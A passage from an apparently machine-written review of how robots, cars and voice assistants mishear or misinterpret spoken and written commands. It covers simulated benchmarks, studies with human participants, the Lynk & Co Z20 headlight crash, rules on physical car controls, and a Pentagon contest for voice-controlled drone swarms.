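| Gemini 4 Argon | 29.5% | 47 minutes |
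| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.4% | 33 minutes |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents and the trained models receive different information and control the robot in different ways. It still suggests that using a general model doesn't guarantee better performance, since both Gemini agents did worse than G0.5. The agents are also far too slow for tasks such as handing someone a cup.

One compromise is to let the general model interpret the request and the trained model move the robot. In a small trial, an agent chose the object and a trained model called DM0.5 picked it up. In three scenes with ten starting positions each, the pair followed every instruction from 7, 6 and 3 positions, while DM0.5 alone scored zero in all three scenes. The pair still failed on 14 of the 30 positions.

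How the interpreter passes on its choice probably matters. If someone says "not the red one, the other one", a general model may correctly rewrite this as "pick up the blue block", but five of the six models that the researchers tested with that order would still have gone for another block. Rewriting worked for Watts and Cui because the wording affected what their robots did. If the wording doesn't affect what a trained model does, the interpreter has to give it the target in some other form, or watch the arm and stop it when it heads for the wrong object.

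The interpreter also makes mistakes of its own, such as treating a literal phrase as an idiom. A trained model that follows its instructions perfectly will then carry out the wrong order.

### Spoken instructions

All of these results come from typed instructions. Nan and colleagues, whose compressed recordings are described in the first section, instead used synthetic speech to test their speech-conditioned version of π0.5 on LIBERO's spatial and object groups. They trained the model on 22 voices and tested it on ten others with accents that were new to it. Each figure in the table comes from 500 attempts.

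| System | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser + π0.5 | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| Speech directly, training voices | 89.2% | 86.0% |
| Speech directly, new accents | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| Simpler direct version, training voices | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Simpler direct version, new accents | 68.4% | 38.0% |

The main model has two separate sets of added weights, one for processing speech and one for the robot's task. The simpler version uses one set for both, and its success rate in the object group fell from 69% to 38% with new accents. The new accents made little difference to the main model, and its small drops could be due to chance. But accented synthetic voices tend to be clear and regular, and the recorded calls described earlier show how much trouble real accents can cause.

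With new accents, the direct model failed about three times as often as the cascade, but it started its first movement after 109 milliseconds instead of 324. Saving a fifth of a second could matter when someone shouts "stop", but it hardly justifies tripling the failures on a request for a bowl. The comparison may have unfairly favored the cascade, because Nan and colleagues label it a "text oracle", which suggests that π0.5 may have received the correct text instead of a transcript with errors.

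The object group is a questionable test of listening because OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on it without any instruction. The simpler version's fall to 38% shows that the sound, and not only the scene, affected what that robot did. Nan and colleagues don't report playing silence to the main model, which would show how much of its 86% depends on the spoken request.

ELLSA (End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act) is the model from the first section that keeps listening while it moves. Wang and colleagues, who built it, report that it does about as well as specialised models in both spoken conversation and robot control. Besides ordinary commands, their tests include questions asked during a long task, such as "Where is the black bowl now?" The correct answer changes from the table to the gripper to the drawer as the robot works. ELLSA also has to reject four kinds of defective instruction, which the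 researchers call visual, semantic, motion and out-of-context.

When a spoken phrase such as "Hold it right there" interrupts ELLSA, the model should reply "Action Cancelled" and stop. But it processes sound and movement in one-second blocks, so it may keep moving for about a second after the interruption begins. In that time, an arm moving at 50 centimetres per second would travel about 50 centimetres.

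Understanding "Hold it right there" or "Fire up the stove" is a small step towards understanding idiom. The speaker of the first doesn't want the robot to hold anything. But the test doesn't contain a sensible literal alternative for either phrase, such as a cup the robot could keep holding or a fire it could light, so success doesn't show how a robot would choose between two readings that both fit the scene.

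The results from synthetic voices don't show how well a robot would understand someone across a noisy room, either. Nan and colleagues don't describe any background noise, echoes or distance from the microphone, all of which caused large errors in the recorded-speech tests. A simulated arm also has no motor noise to drown out the command.

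## Experiments with people and physical robots

A simulated robot gets only the instructions that researchers write for it. Experiments with human participants show what people say to a robot in the same room, whether they notice when it misunderstands them, and how they respond.

### A hidden operator

Many of these experiments use the Wizard of Oz method. The participant believes that the robot works by itself, but a hidden person listens, decides how the robot should interpret each remark, and controls its replies and movements. Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025), in *Can you pass that tool?*, chose this method because software couldn't yet understand indirect requests as well as people do, and because the robot's breakdowns might have affected the results.

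The operator can follow a fixed rule, such as taking every hint literally, so researchers can compare people who met a literal robot with people who met one that understood them. The comparison shows how people talk to a robot with a given ability and how they respond to a given mistake. It can't show how often real software would make the mistake, because the researchers decide that in advance. It also leaves out most mishearing, since a human operator does the listening.

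The method works only if participants believe the robot is acting on its own. Williams and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they agreed that someone was controlling the robot remotely. The most common answer was 1, but the median was 5, so many had doubts and may have spoken to the robot partly as they would to a person.

### Ordering from a robot waiter

In the study by Williams and colleagues mentioned earlier, 49 people gave a robot three orders. About half ordered courses from it in a pretend restaurant, and the rest told it which towers of cans to knock down. The robot always obeyed direct commands. In each setting, it understood indirect requests from about half the participants and took requests from the others literally.

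Of the 295 remarks about the task, 52% were indirect requests, and 69% of the participants made at least one. On average, indirect requests made up 75% of a person's remarks in the restaurant but only 16% with the towers. People apparently bring their restaurant manners to a robot waiter, but they have no similar conventions to follow when asking a robot to demolish cans. The share for a household robot could fall anywhere in between.

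The paper is inconsistent about whether people stopped making indirect requests when they didn't work. According to its abstract, such requests are common even with robots that can't understand them, but according to its discussion, the results don't support the prediction that people would keep preferring them. The median share of indirect requests was 100% with the robot that understood them and 40% with the one that took them literally. Someone who tried two indirect requests and then gave all three orders directly would score 40%, so the figure is compatible with people learning quickly.

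One participant asked a robot for water indirectly ten times, with requests such as "Can I have one water?" and "May you please bring me one water?", before trying "My order is water", which worked. The same person then ordered cakes and noodles with "My order is…". The robot had been repeating "Please tell me your order", so its wording may have suggested the phrase. Williams and colleagues think that people told at the start to use direct commands might never have tried anything else.

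Afterwards, 34 of the 49 participants said they would phrase their commands differently next time, though only 13 made clear how. Seven would be more direct, and all seven had interacted with the literal robot. One of them planned to "speak to the robot very literally, not like a human". The remaining six of the 13 would be less direct, mostly out of curiosity.

People needed some extra time and patience with the literal robot. They made a median of six remarks to give their three orders, compared with four for the robot that understood. They rated the literal robot's comprehension 7 out of 10, compared with 10 for the other, but still had a favourable opinion of it. Because the literal robot only failed to act and never did anything wrong, the experiment measures how inconvenient such a robot is, but not how dangerous a robot could be if it acted on a bad guess.

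Williams and colleagues estimate that a robot unable to handle indirect requests could misunderstand as many as 46% of the things people say to it. The rate would be that high only if the robot failed on every form of indirect request, including "Can you…?", and commercial assistants could already handle some of these. IEEE Spectrum's *How Not to Order Water from a Robot Waiter*, a news report on the experiment, reports that Google Assistant counted when asked "Can you count to 10?" Indirect requests with no standard form are harder to handle, and people often use them when working alongside a robot.

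### When the robot takes the hint

Zhang and colleagues had 36 people do three tasks with TIAGo, a robot with a head, a torso and an arm. In the first, the person and the robot built a structure from foam bricks, following a picture that only the person could see. In the second, they arranged nine cubes by texture, which only the person could feel, and by version, which only the robot could read from a printed marker. In the third, the robot held a six-sided block and turned it while the person sanded each face.

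One operator moved the arm from behind a one-way mirror. Another sat beside the robot in plain view and chose its replies on a laptop. Participants were told that this second person was there to press the emergency stop, and none reported noticing what the laptop was for.

The robot acted on indirect requests from half the participants and took those from the other half literally. When someone said "Let's move on to the third column", the literal robot replied "It's a good suggestion" and stayed still. When someone sanding the block said "And the last one" to ask for the last face, it did nothing.

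After each job, participants rated the robot and the teamwork. The researchers' statistical model gives a coefficient β for the effect of understanding on each rating, which is easier to read as an odds ratio:

odds ratio = e^β

An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were three times as high with the robot that understood. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

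| What people rated | β | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| How smoothly the team worked | 0.96 | 2.6 | 1.2 to 5.8 |
| Whether they shared a goal with the robot | 2.31 | 10 | 2.8 to 36 |
| Trust in the robot's performance | 1.11 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 7.9 |
| How human-like it seemed | 2.71 | 15 | 4.0 to 56 |

All four ratings favour the robot that understood, but the ranges are wide, and those for smoothness and trust begin only just above 1. The ratings are also opinions, and the study didn't report whether the teams finished faster or made fewer mistakes. Part of the effect may come just from having a robot that moves when asked, since the literal one often did nothing. Most participants were aged 18 to 25, and the researchers had screened out anyone with a strong dislike of robots.

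The more useful finding for robot builders is that people in the literal group often didn't realise the robot had misinterpreted them. They thought it had misheard, so they repeated the same indirect request slowly, word by word, which couldn't help because the robot had already heard the words correctly. Most eventually worked out that it needed direct commands, although they sometimes went back to indirect requests, and one participant still preferred them even after learning that they didn't work.

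Some participants said they would want direct commands for jobs where a misunderstanding could do harm. Others gave looser hints once they were confident the robot shared their understanding of the task. People may therefore give vaguer hints to a robot as it gets better at interpreting them, and its error rate could fall less than its makers expect. Nobody measured this effect, and it would be easy to miss in a test with a fixed list of sentences.

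In one case in the experiment, the literal robot's mistake would have been safer. A participant began explaining where a blue block needed to go, then said "Oh, actually. Wait." The robot that understood had already started to move the block and had to stop halfway. Under the literal rule, it would have thanked the participant for the information and not moved.

### How people correct mistakes

A robot that does the wrong thing gives people something more definite to correct than one that does nothing. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) asked 42 people to teach a "trainee robot" to sort laundry. Participants had to use their own words and gestures to tell it which of four baskets each of 12 items belonged in.

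The trainee was a professional actor in mirrored sunglasses. With 26 of the participants, the actor deliberately got six of the items wrong, usually by dropping them in the wrong basket. The actor then helped half of these participants correct the mistakes and waited for the other half to do it themselves. The actor made no deliberate errors with the remaining 16 participants.

People corrected the trainee in several ways:

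- They repeated the instruction, often noticeably louder.
- They added detail. One person described the right basket and then the wrong one too: "not the one far from you".
- They explained the mistake. When the actor threw an item at one participant, the reply was "I'm not a basket, this is a basket".
- They stepped in early, with remarks such as "No, not that one" before the item fell.
- They gave up and did the job themselves.

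A robot would need to handle each of these corrections differently. "No, not that one" requires it to stop at once, while an explanation should change what it does with the next item. Loud repetition is the least informative because it doesn't show whether the robot misheard, misunderstood or let go too soon.

Many people also blamed themselves. They said "sorry" 31 times while sorting items that involved an error and 15 times with other items. People talked more when things went wrong, so the difference in raw counts doesn't prove that errors made them more apologetic. But some did doubt their own instructions, even though the actor was making mistakes on purpose. A robot that learns from people could take such an apology as evidence that it had followed a bad instruction correctly.

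Reactions also faded with repeated errors. One participant laughed, smiled and leaned forward at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Barnard and colleagues suggest that robots could use laughter, gestures and similar signals to detect when a person has noticed an error. These signals may be weakest with the robots that make the most mistakes, because their owners have got used to the errors.

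Participants could see that they were talking to a person, so they may have been more polite and patient than they would have been with a machine. The actor's errors were also mostly errors of action, such as putting a sock in the wrong basket. The study shows how people respond to such errors, but not whether they respond differently when the cause is a misheard word.

### Mistakes that only a transcript reveals

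People can correct only the mistakes they notice. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, studied Pepper, a talking robot with no hidden operator, at a Paris science museum. A speech recogniser transcribed what visitors said, and a simple chatbot chose a reply and a gesture based only on the transcript. A tablet on the robot's chest showed some visitors the transcript for three seconds after they finished speaking, but stayed blank for others.

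In one recording, a woman asked the robot in French to look up. It declined, and she thought it was refusing to look up. A bystander who had read the tablet told her that the robot had heard *laver* ("clean") instead of *lever* ("raise"). She asked again, stressing *lever*.

In another case, a woman asked "can I shake your hand?" and the tablet displayed "can you close your hand". The robot raised an arm with its hand closed. She took this for an awkward handshake and reached for the hand. The gesture was seen as a mistake after a bystander said that the robot had understood "close the hand".

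People mentioned the transcript in 23 of the 54 recorded conversations where it was displayed, and in nine of these someone read it and changed their mind about what the robot had just done. Rudaz and Licoppe conclude that the people present decide whether a robot's action is a success or a failure, and that the transcript changes the evidence they have for deciding. They warn designers that displaying a transcript can have unintended effects.

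The warning is reasonable for a chat at a museum, where the handshake was going well enough until the transcript spoiled it. It would be less reasonable if the robot had been asked to fetch medicine. The recogniser had made its error before anyone looked at the tablet, and reading the transcript meant that a person could notice the misunderstanding and correct it. Experiments that rely on people to report a robot's mistakes will miss some of them, because a misunderstanding can produce a response that happens to fit.

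A transcript can show people that a robot misheard them, but not that it misinterpreted them. For Zhang and colleagues' literal robot, the transcript would have matched exactly what the person said. Seeing that the robot had heard them correctly might at least have stopped people from repeating themselves slowly.

Showing a transcript also draws people's eyes away from the robot. Rudaz and Licoppe tracked the gaze of 44 visitors for three seconds after each of their first 20 remarks, a minute per person. With the transcript, visitors looked at the part of the tablet where it appeared for an average of 27 seconds and at the robot's head and body for 18. With a blank tablet, the averages were 6 and 38 seconds, respectively. Looking away from Pepper does no harm, but someone standing next to an industrial arm should probably be watching it.

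### Failures that researchers remember

Williams, Zhang and Barnard and their colleagues all staged the failures they studied, but Förster and colleagues (2023), in *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, collected unplanned ones. To attend a workshop that Förster's group held in 2022, roboticists, linguists and others had to describe their most memorable failure with a speech interface.

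| What the person said | What the machine did |
|---|---|
| "Can you direct me to the exit please", to a hospital receptionist robot | Heard "Netflix" instead of "the exit" and made small talk about waiting |
| "Yes thanks", when a library robot asked if its directions were clear | Took it as "no thanks" and repeated the directions |
| "Where to find my Mr Right" | Named a place called "Mr & Mrs Right" and said it was far away |
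| "Huh?", when Siri asked who an email was for | Looked for "huh" in the contacts |
| The name of a song, to Alexa | Played a different song with the same or a similar name, however often the person asked |

"Mr Right" is the clearest failure with a figurative phrase in any of this work. The machine recognized the words correctly but matched them to a real place.

The library robot's mistake came from an earlier fix. Its recogniser had trouble telling "yes" from "no", so the designers had added "no thanks" to a list of refusals for use when the robot offered something. The software then applied the same list to a question about directions. It also allowed only one meaning per remark, but the visitor was both confirming that the directions were clear and thanking the robot.

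Other failures involved ordinary words. Most of the speech recognisers tested for a vineyard robot had trouble with "grape", "bunch" and "branch", the most important words for its work. In the laundry study, people used "right" for a direction, for agreement ("Right, OK") and for emphasis ("right in front of you"). A robot that treats every "right" as a direction would turn when someone was only agreeing with it.

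Förster and colleagues claim that published research is skewed towards success and that careful records of failure are very rare. They base this on the experience of people in the field, not on a count of papers. They add that most studies of failure use errors researchers planned in advance, which is true of most of the experiments described here. If they are right, success rates in published papers overstate how well these robots work in ordinary use. Their own list of failures can't be used to correct those rates, because people chose the stories for being memorable and nobody recorded how many conversations went well.

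### A proposed common test

The workshop also tried to design one test that would expose most of these failures, but couldn't agree on one, mainly because the field has no accepted classification of what can go wrong. Some participants suggested at least two tests, one for casual conversation and another for dangerous work, such as removing radioactive material.

In *Towards an Extensible Benchmark for Spoken Dialogue with Social Robots*, Kennington, Mead and colleagues (2026) proposed a puzzle for a person and a robot to solve together. The robot can see the finished shape, but the person, who moves the pieces, can't. Two more pieces are hidden behind dividers, and at least one of them is needed for the puzzle. The person may swap each hidden piece for another only once, so a wrong swap loses the game. The pieces have odd shapes and some share a colour, so the players have to agree on what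 to call them.

The suggested scores include the number of puzzles completed, the time taken, and how often each player asks for clarification. Laboratories could then make the game harder. One version adds noise from alarms, passing cars or the robot's own motors, or randomly changes words in the recogniser's output. In another, the robot cannot use certain words, such as "red" or "left". In others, the person is reluctant to help, or the players swap roles and the robot moves the pieces.

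The rule about swapping is a good feature because it adds a step that can't be undone, which gives an unsure player a reason to ask first, as with a robot about to drain a bath. In the basic version, the robot gives the instructions and the person carries them out, so only the version with reversed roles would test whether a robot can follow spoken orders. None of the versions includes idioms or sarcasm, and the list of scores doesn't include wrong actions taken without asking. Kennington and colleagues present the game as a first sketch for others to criticise, and it has no results yet.

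### When the robot understands and still fails

A robot can interpret a command correctly and still fail to carry it out. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning for General Purpose Service Robots*, Da Mota Bruno, Sim and Hagiwara (2026) gave a Toyota Human Support Robot ten household tasks in a laboratory laid out as four rooms. A language model turned each command into a series of steps, such as going to the dining table, finding the cola, grasping it, returning and handing it over. All ten plans were correct, but the robot completed only six tasks.

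The paper describes three of the four failures. The vision software didn't detect a bottle of green tea under the room's lighting. The robot failed to identify a person by the colour of their shirt within its 30-second limit, although the person was in view the whole time. An error in the robot's estimate of its own position left it standing in the wrong place when it was supposed to follow someone who was waving. Better language understanding wouldn't have prevented any of these. Most of the failures in *Instruct2Act* were also unrelated to language.

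Six successes in ten trials are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, and ten correct plans in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of correct planning as low as 72%. The commands were also unusually easy to interpret. In the study's larger planning test, the commands came from a program written for a robot competition, which produces plain requests like "Take the cola on the table and pass it to me." The paper describes no speech input, so nothing could be misheard, and it mentions no idioms or jokes.

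Planning was much less reliable in that larger test, which used 100 commands and no robot. The researchers' method sorts each command into one of 28 types, then gives the model only the instructions for that type. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned 88% of the commands correctly, while two models small enough to run on a laptop planned 54% and 33% correctly. With all the instructions in a single prompt, the figures fell to 81%, 17% and 7%. One plan made from the single prompt would have had the robot pick up the cola and release it at the table, without first returning to the person who had asked for it.

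Even the better scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers supplied the correct type for each command instead of having the model work it out. A robot using a small onboard model could therefore often fail at planning, even with clear written commands and working cameras and wheels.

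## Accidents and deployments of machines that obey speech

In most of the experiments described above, a robot's mistake wasted a few seconds of someone's time. Mistakes can be more dangerous in cars, because people talk to them while driving at speed. About 85% of new cars in China in 2025, or 19.4 million, had voice control, according to market research cited in *“师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后* (黄, 2026), a report for the business outlet Yicai.

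### The Lynk & Co crash

On 25 February 2026, a man was driving a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, at night on an unlit motorway in Guangxi, in southern China. According to 吳's report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *領克語音識別錯熄全車燈光 車主喚開竟答「仲未識喔」 官方回應*, he wanted to turn off the reading lights in the cabin and said "Lynk, Lynk, turn off all reading lights". Every light on the car went out, including the headlights. He asked for them back on, but spoke too fast for the software to recognise the request. He kept asking, and the assistant answered that it couldn't do that yet. The car then hit the guardrail. 吳 reports no injuries.

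The evidence for these steps varies in strength.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The driver asked for "all reading lights" to go off | His own account |
| The headlights went off because of a voice command | His account, confirmed by the company |
| The software missed his next request because he spoke too fast | His own account |
| The assistant answered later requests with "can't do that yet" | Dashcam recording |
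| The car hit the guardrail | Dashcam recording |
| The darkness caused the crash | His account and the order of events |

Ismail (2026) notes in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* that it is rare to have both proof of such an incident and an admission from the carmaker. In this case, Mu Jun, a deputy general manager at Lynk & Co's sales company, confirmed that a voice error had turned off the headlights of a moving Z20, apologised and announced a software update. His statement, which appears in World Journal's *駕駛喊「關閱讀燈」 領克語音系統竟滅大燈…撞車了*, didn't mention the crash, the driver's words or the cause of the error.

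The reports also disagree on when the crash happened and who gave the command. 吳 puts the crash in the early hours of 25 February, but Mu Jun wrote on the 26th that it had happened "last night". Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026), published within a day or so of the crash, reports that a passenger triggered the command by accident, while in the other accounts the driver gave it on purpose.

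### Misheard or misinterpreted?

News reports mostly describe the error as a misinterpretation. Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) states this as fact. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* says only that the system "apparently" took the request to cover all the car's lights. In Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), Zhang Xiang, who heads an association of vehicle engineers, blamed both voice recognition and control logic.

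The car's response to the driver's sentence has at least three possible explanations. In Chinese, the sentence is 关闭所有阅读灯, and without 阅读 ("reading") it becomes a valid order to turn off all lights. The recogniser may have dropped those two characters, a character error rate of 2/7, or 29%. It may instead have transcribed the sentence correctly, and the next stage may have matched it to the closest command on its list, "turn off all lights". Or both stages may have worked, and the software that controls the lamps may have wrongly grouped the reading lights with the headlights.

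Repeating the sentence in a quiet, parked Z20 with the old software could narrow down the cause. If the headlights went off every time, road noise wasn't the cause. The transcript would show whether the system had picked up the word "reading". Owners of the brand told Gasgoo that they had noticed the flaw long before the crash, which suggests a repeatable fault rather than a single mishearing, but Gasgoo doesn't report what words they had used.

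### Three failures in a row

Whatever the cause, the driver asked for the reading lights and the car acted on all its lights. Dropping a condition such as "reading" from a description never makes the set it describes smaller. As with the tortoise's heat lamp in the first section, the plural gave the software no reason to ask which lights he meant. "All reading lights" is about as clear as a spoken request can be, though 吳 reports that some people online blamed the driver for giving an unclear command.

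The second failure was the lack of an interlock, a fixed rule that blocks an action in given conditions. In other cars, according to Gasgoo, the software checks the speed and whether it is night before acting, then rejects a dangerous command or asks for confirmation. Such a rule would have kept the headlights on whether the recogniser had misheard the driver or a later stage had misinterpreted him.

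Finally, although one sentence had turned the headlights off, the driver couldn't turn them back on by voice, even after several attempts. He couldn't tell from the reply "can't do that yet" whether the software hadn't recognised his words, in which case speaking slowly might have helped, or had no command for turning the headlights on, in which case repeating himself was useless. None of the reports cited here gives the car's speed, but at 100 km/h a car would travel 111 metres in the dark during a four-second exchange with the assistant.

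Turning the headlights back on by hand was difficult too. According to World Journal, the Z20 has no physical headlight switch, only a menu on the screen, although a lever by the steering wheel controls the wipers and some of the lights. Experienced owners told Gasgoo that drivers could work around the problem by holding the high-beam lever until they could restart the system.

The lawyer Lei Wen told Gasgoo that the owner could sue the manufacturer and the seller if the voice error and the lack of a physical emergency control amount to a product defect. He said the manufacturer's liability could shrink if it had given buyers a complete manual and proper warnings.

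### Other cars and the word "all"

After the crash, owners of other makes tried similar commands in their own cars. The results in the table come from World Journal.

| Car | "Turn off the headlights" | "Turn off all the lights" |
|---|---|---|
| Zeekr 007 | Refused | Turned off every light |
| Deepal | Not reported | Told the driver to do it by hand, but had already turned them off |
| Tesla | Refused until the car is parked | Not reported |
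| Xiaomi | Refused until the car is in Park | Not reported |

The Zeekr result is the most informative. The car's designers had blocked requests to turn off the headlights, but a broader phrase still turned them off, apparently because the block applied to the command and not to the lamps. Afterwards, pushing the light lever forward did nothing, and the owner had to pull it back to get the high beams on. Zeekr belongs to the same corporate group as Lynk & Co, so the two may share software, though none of these reports contains that claim.

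The Deepal case shows why a machine's spoken reply is weak evidence of what it has done. A driver who trusted the reply would have believed the headlights were still on, and in daylight or on a well-lit street might not have noticed for some time that they were off.

Each result comes from a single try by one owner, and the Zeekr was standing still in Drive when its owner tested it. News18a's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026) reports that Zeekrs also obeyed the command to turn off "all the lights" while driving, but the article appears to be machine-edited and gives no details of a test. As the blanks in the table show, nobody in these reports gave a Tesla or a Xiaomi that command, so their refusals of other commands don't show that they would have refused it.

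### What the updates changed

Within about a day, Lynk & Co sent out an update that added the missing interlock, so drivers can now turn off the headlights of a moving Z20 only by hand. Mu Jun did not promise in the statement that the car would interpret "all reading lights" correctly, or that drivers could turn the headlights back on by voice. According to InsideEVs, the Z20 is sold in Europe as the Lynk & Co 02, and it was unclear whether cars outside China had the same fault.

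Zeekr's cars now turn off their outside lights by voice only when the car is in Park and the command clearly names those lights. The company also began checking every other function that affects driving safety. Deepal said its fault was an isolated bug that it had fixed.

According to a Caixin summary labeled AI-generated, Lynk & Co issued no formal recall, though some experts wanted one for transparency. A recall publicly records the defect and the number of cars affected, whereas an ordinary update may leave little trace. Chinese regulators have tried to close this gap. IT之家's *市场监管总局：绝不让营销话术成为掩盖汽车安全隐患的遮羞布* (2026) describes a 2025 notice that forbids carmakers from using remote updates to hide defects or avoid recalls, and a September 2026 national standard with rules for recalls carried out by software update. In the first nine months of 2026, carmakers recalled 20.4 million internet-connected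 cars, 71% of them after pressure from regulators. These figures cover all kinds of defects and don't show how many involved voice control.

### The sunroof that stayed open

A few months after the crash, a passenger in a ride-hailing van on the island of Hainan filmed the opposite failure. According to 黄, heavy rain began while the sunroof was open, and the driver repeatedly shouted "close the sunroof" with no effect. Everyone inside got soaked before he closed it by hand. The passenger said the driver had told them that the system opened the sunroof on its own.

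An engineer at Xinghe Zhilian gave 黄 several possible reasons. Rain, wind and road noise drown out the voice, and damp can affect a microphone in the roof. The car may also have had weak noise-reduction hardware, a poor network connection or an electrical fault, which would have nothing to do with speech. The engineer was explaining what can go wrong in a storm, not reporting on an inspection of this van.

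If noise was the cause, the open sunroof made the command to close it harder to recognise. A driver most needs to close the roof when rain is pouring in, which is also when the microphone picks up the most noise. Tests with the roof closed would miss this problem. The van's manual control limited the harm to wet clothes, and a headlight switch might have similarly limited the harm in the Z20.

### What owners complain about

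Surveys of owners cover many more cars than news stories do, but they group voice control with other features. J.D. Power (2026) surveyed people in China who had owned a new car for two to six months about its smart features. "Unstable or inaccurate" operation made up 48% of their complaints, and the score for how well these features work fell for the first time in four years.

Another J.D. Power survey, which 黄 reports, found 231 problems per 100 new electric and hybrid cars. Infotainment, the category that includes voice control, accounted for 14.3% of them, or about 33 per 100 cars. Owners' complaints about voice control included failures on long commands, slow responses and stilted interaction.

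Neither figure is an error rate for spoken commands, because an owner may report one problem whether the car ignores a request every morning or turned off the headlights once. People also report only the mistakes they notice. The surveys suggest that the assistants' ordinary failures are common enough to annoy people. That makes a single bad accident easier to believe but doesn't help estimate how often one will happen.

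### China's draft rule on physical controls

On 12 February 2026, thirteen days before the crash by Caixin's timeline, China's industry ministry published a draft national standard relevant to the missing switch. The draft, of GB 4094 on vehicle controls and their symbols, would replace the 2016 version, according to IGARR's *China* (2026). 黄 reports that it would require physical controls for 19 functions and ban gear selection by screen alone.

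VTC News' *Từ 2027, xe mới ở Trung Quốc có thể phải có nút* lists the technical requirements. Each control must have a working surface of at least 10 by 10 millimetres, stay in a fixed place and give feedback that the driver can feel or hear. Drivers must be able to use it without looking, and basic functions must keep working if the central system fails or loses power.

Reports differ on whether the 19 functions include headlights. tv3.lt's *Kinija nusprendė grąžinti mygtukus į automobilius* lists them, along with the rear fog lamp. VTC News lists turn signals, hazard lights, wipers, windows and several other controls, but not headlights. A second proposal, a draft notice that four ministries published on 10 October 2026, would cover headlights either way. According to TMTPost's *多部门拟规范汽车采用虚拟操纵件替代传统物理按键的产品*, it would let carmakers use touch controls for lights, wipers and defrosting only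 if the car also has physical ones.

Neither proposal was in force by then. The public could comment on GB 4094 until 13 April, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. In late August, *汽车实体按键归来，营销噱头不能凌驾安全之上* (白, 2026) still described it as planned for July 2027. After the October notice, tv3.lt also called it a draft, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2027 and a transition period the government had not yet settled.

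A headlight switch would let drivers recover from a mistake like the Z20's, but it wouldn't prevent it. The car could still turn off its headlights when someone asks for the reading lights to go off. The driver would then have to realise what had happened and reach for the switch, which takes perhaps a second or two. That is much better than searching through a menu, but a car at 100 km/h would still travel 28 to 56 metres without lights in that time.

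### Speech not meant for the machine

In Gasgoo's version of the crash, a passenger set off the command by accident. This would be a case of unintended activation, in which a machine reacts to speech that nobody meant as a command. The driver's account makes this unlikely, because he says he addressed the car by name.

Designers can reduce the risk by requiring a deliberate signal before a command. According to *Voice Commands*, a section of a Tesla owner's manual, the driver presses a button on the steering wheel and waits for a chime. Passengers can start with "Hey Tesla" if that feature is on. A wake phrase is less reliable than a button because people on the radio or in the back seat can say something that sounds like it.

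Many Chinese cars are moving away from such signals. 黄 names three features whose market share grew several-fold between 2023 and 2025. One lets people give commands without a wake phrase, another keeps the assistant listening after the first command, and the third lets people operate anything on the screen by saying its label. Each makes the car more convenient and increases the amount of ordinary talk it might mistake for a command.

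A car without a wake phrase has to decide whether each sentence is a command, and since most sentences aren't, even a small error rate causes trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family says 1,000 sentences to one another on a long drive and gives the car ten commands. If the software accepts 95% of real commands and wrongly accepts 1% of everything else, the share of accepted sentences that nobody meant for the car is

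(1,000 × 0.01) / (1,000 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.95) = 51%

Few of those ten wrongly accepted sentences would match anything the car can do. One that could is "Did you turn off all the lights?", asked about the house the people in the car have just left. The designers could make the software stricter, but it would then reject more real commands, perhaps including a frightened driver's request to turn the headlights back on.

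A button avoids most of this problem but not the others. If a driver presses it, waits for the chime and asks for the reading lights to go off, the car can still turn off the headlights.

### Drone swarms that take spoken orders

Armed forces want spoken control of machines that can do far more damage than a car. In January 2026, the Pentagon announced a $100 million prize contest for software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* describes a six-month contest that starts with software alone and moves to live vehicles. Later phases include sharing information about targets and, finally, "launch to termination". A defence official said how people and machines interact would affect how lethal the systems are.

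The Pentagon's example of a command is "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (USVs are uncrewed boats). The command is short and free of idiom, but misinterpreting nearly any word could cause a serious error. If the software took "east" for "west", the boats would end up ten kilometres from where the commander wanted them. "All" is ambiguous, as it was in the Zeekr, because it could mean every pod under this commander or every pod in the area.

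At least two of the winning entries in the first selection included OpenAI technology. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not fly the drones, handle weapons or choose targets. OpenAI called its role cursory and said that two of its partners had included its open-source model in their bids.

A document for one of these entries shows how the companies planned to divide the work. Applied Intuition, a defence contractor, would provide the interface and some of the digital commands. Noda AI would supply the "orchestration" software that controls the drones, and Sierra Nevada Corporation would fit the parts together. A diagram places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines, in a box labelled "Orchestrator". The label suggests a larger role than translation, but it is weak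 evidence.

According to the same story, some defence officials want to limit generative AI to translation so that it can't control how the drones behave. The limit would stop a language model from choosing targets on its own, but the model could still mistranslate a command. The Z20's assistant had no control over steering or speed either. It only had to turn a sentence into an instruction, and one wrong instruction was enough. The safety of this design therefore depends on whether a person or a separate program checks the digital instruction before the drones receive it. Several people who spoke to Bloomberg worried about systems in which no human makes that check.

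TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are among the competitors. It questions whether voice would speed up command or just add another layer, and notes that enemy jamming and limited bandwidth make swarms hard to coordinate. Jamming would make a misheard order harder to take back, because drones built to carry on without contact would keep following it.

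Both articles date from early in the contest, so they describe proposals rather than results. Neither gives an error rate for the speech software, in quiet or in battlefield noise. Without one, outsiders can't judge whether a commander's order would reach the drones correctly 90% of the time or 99.9%.

### Incident databases and missing cases

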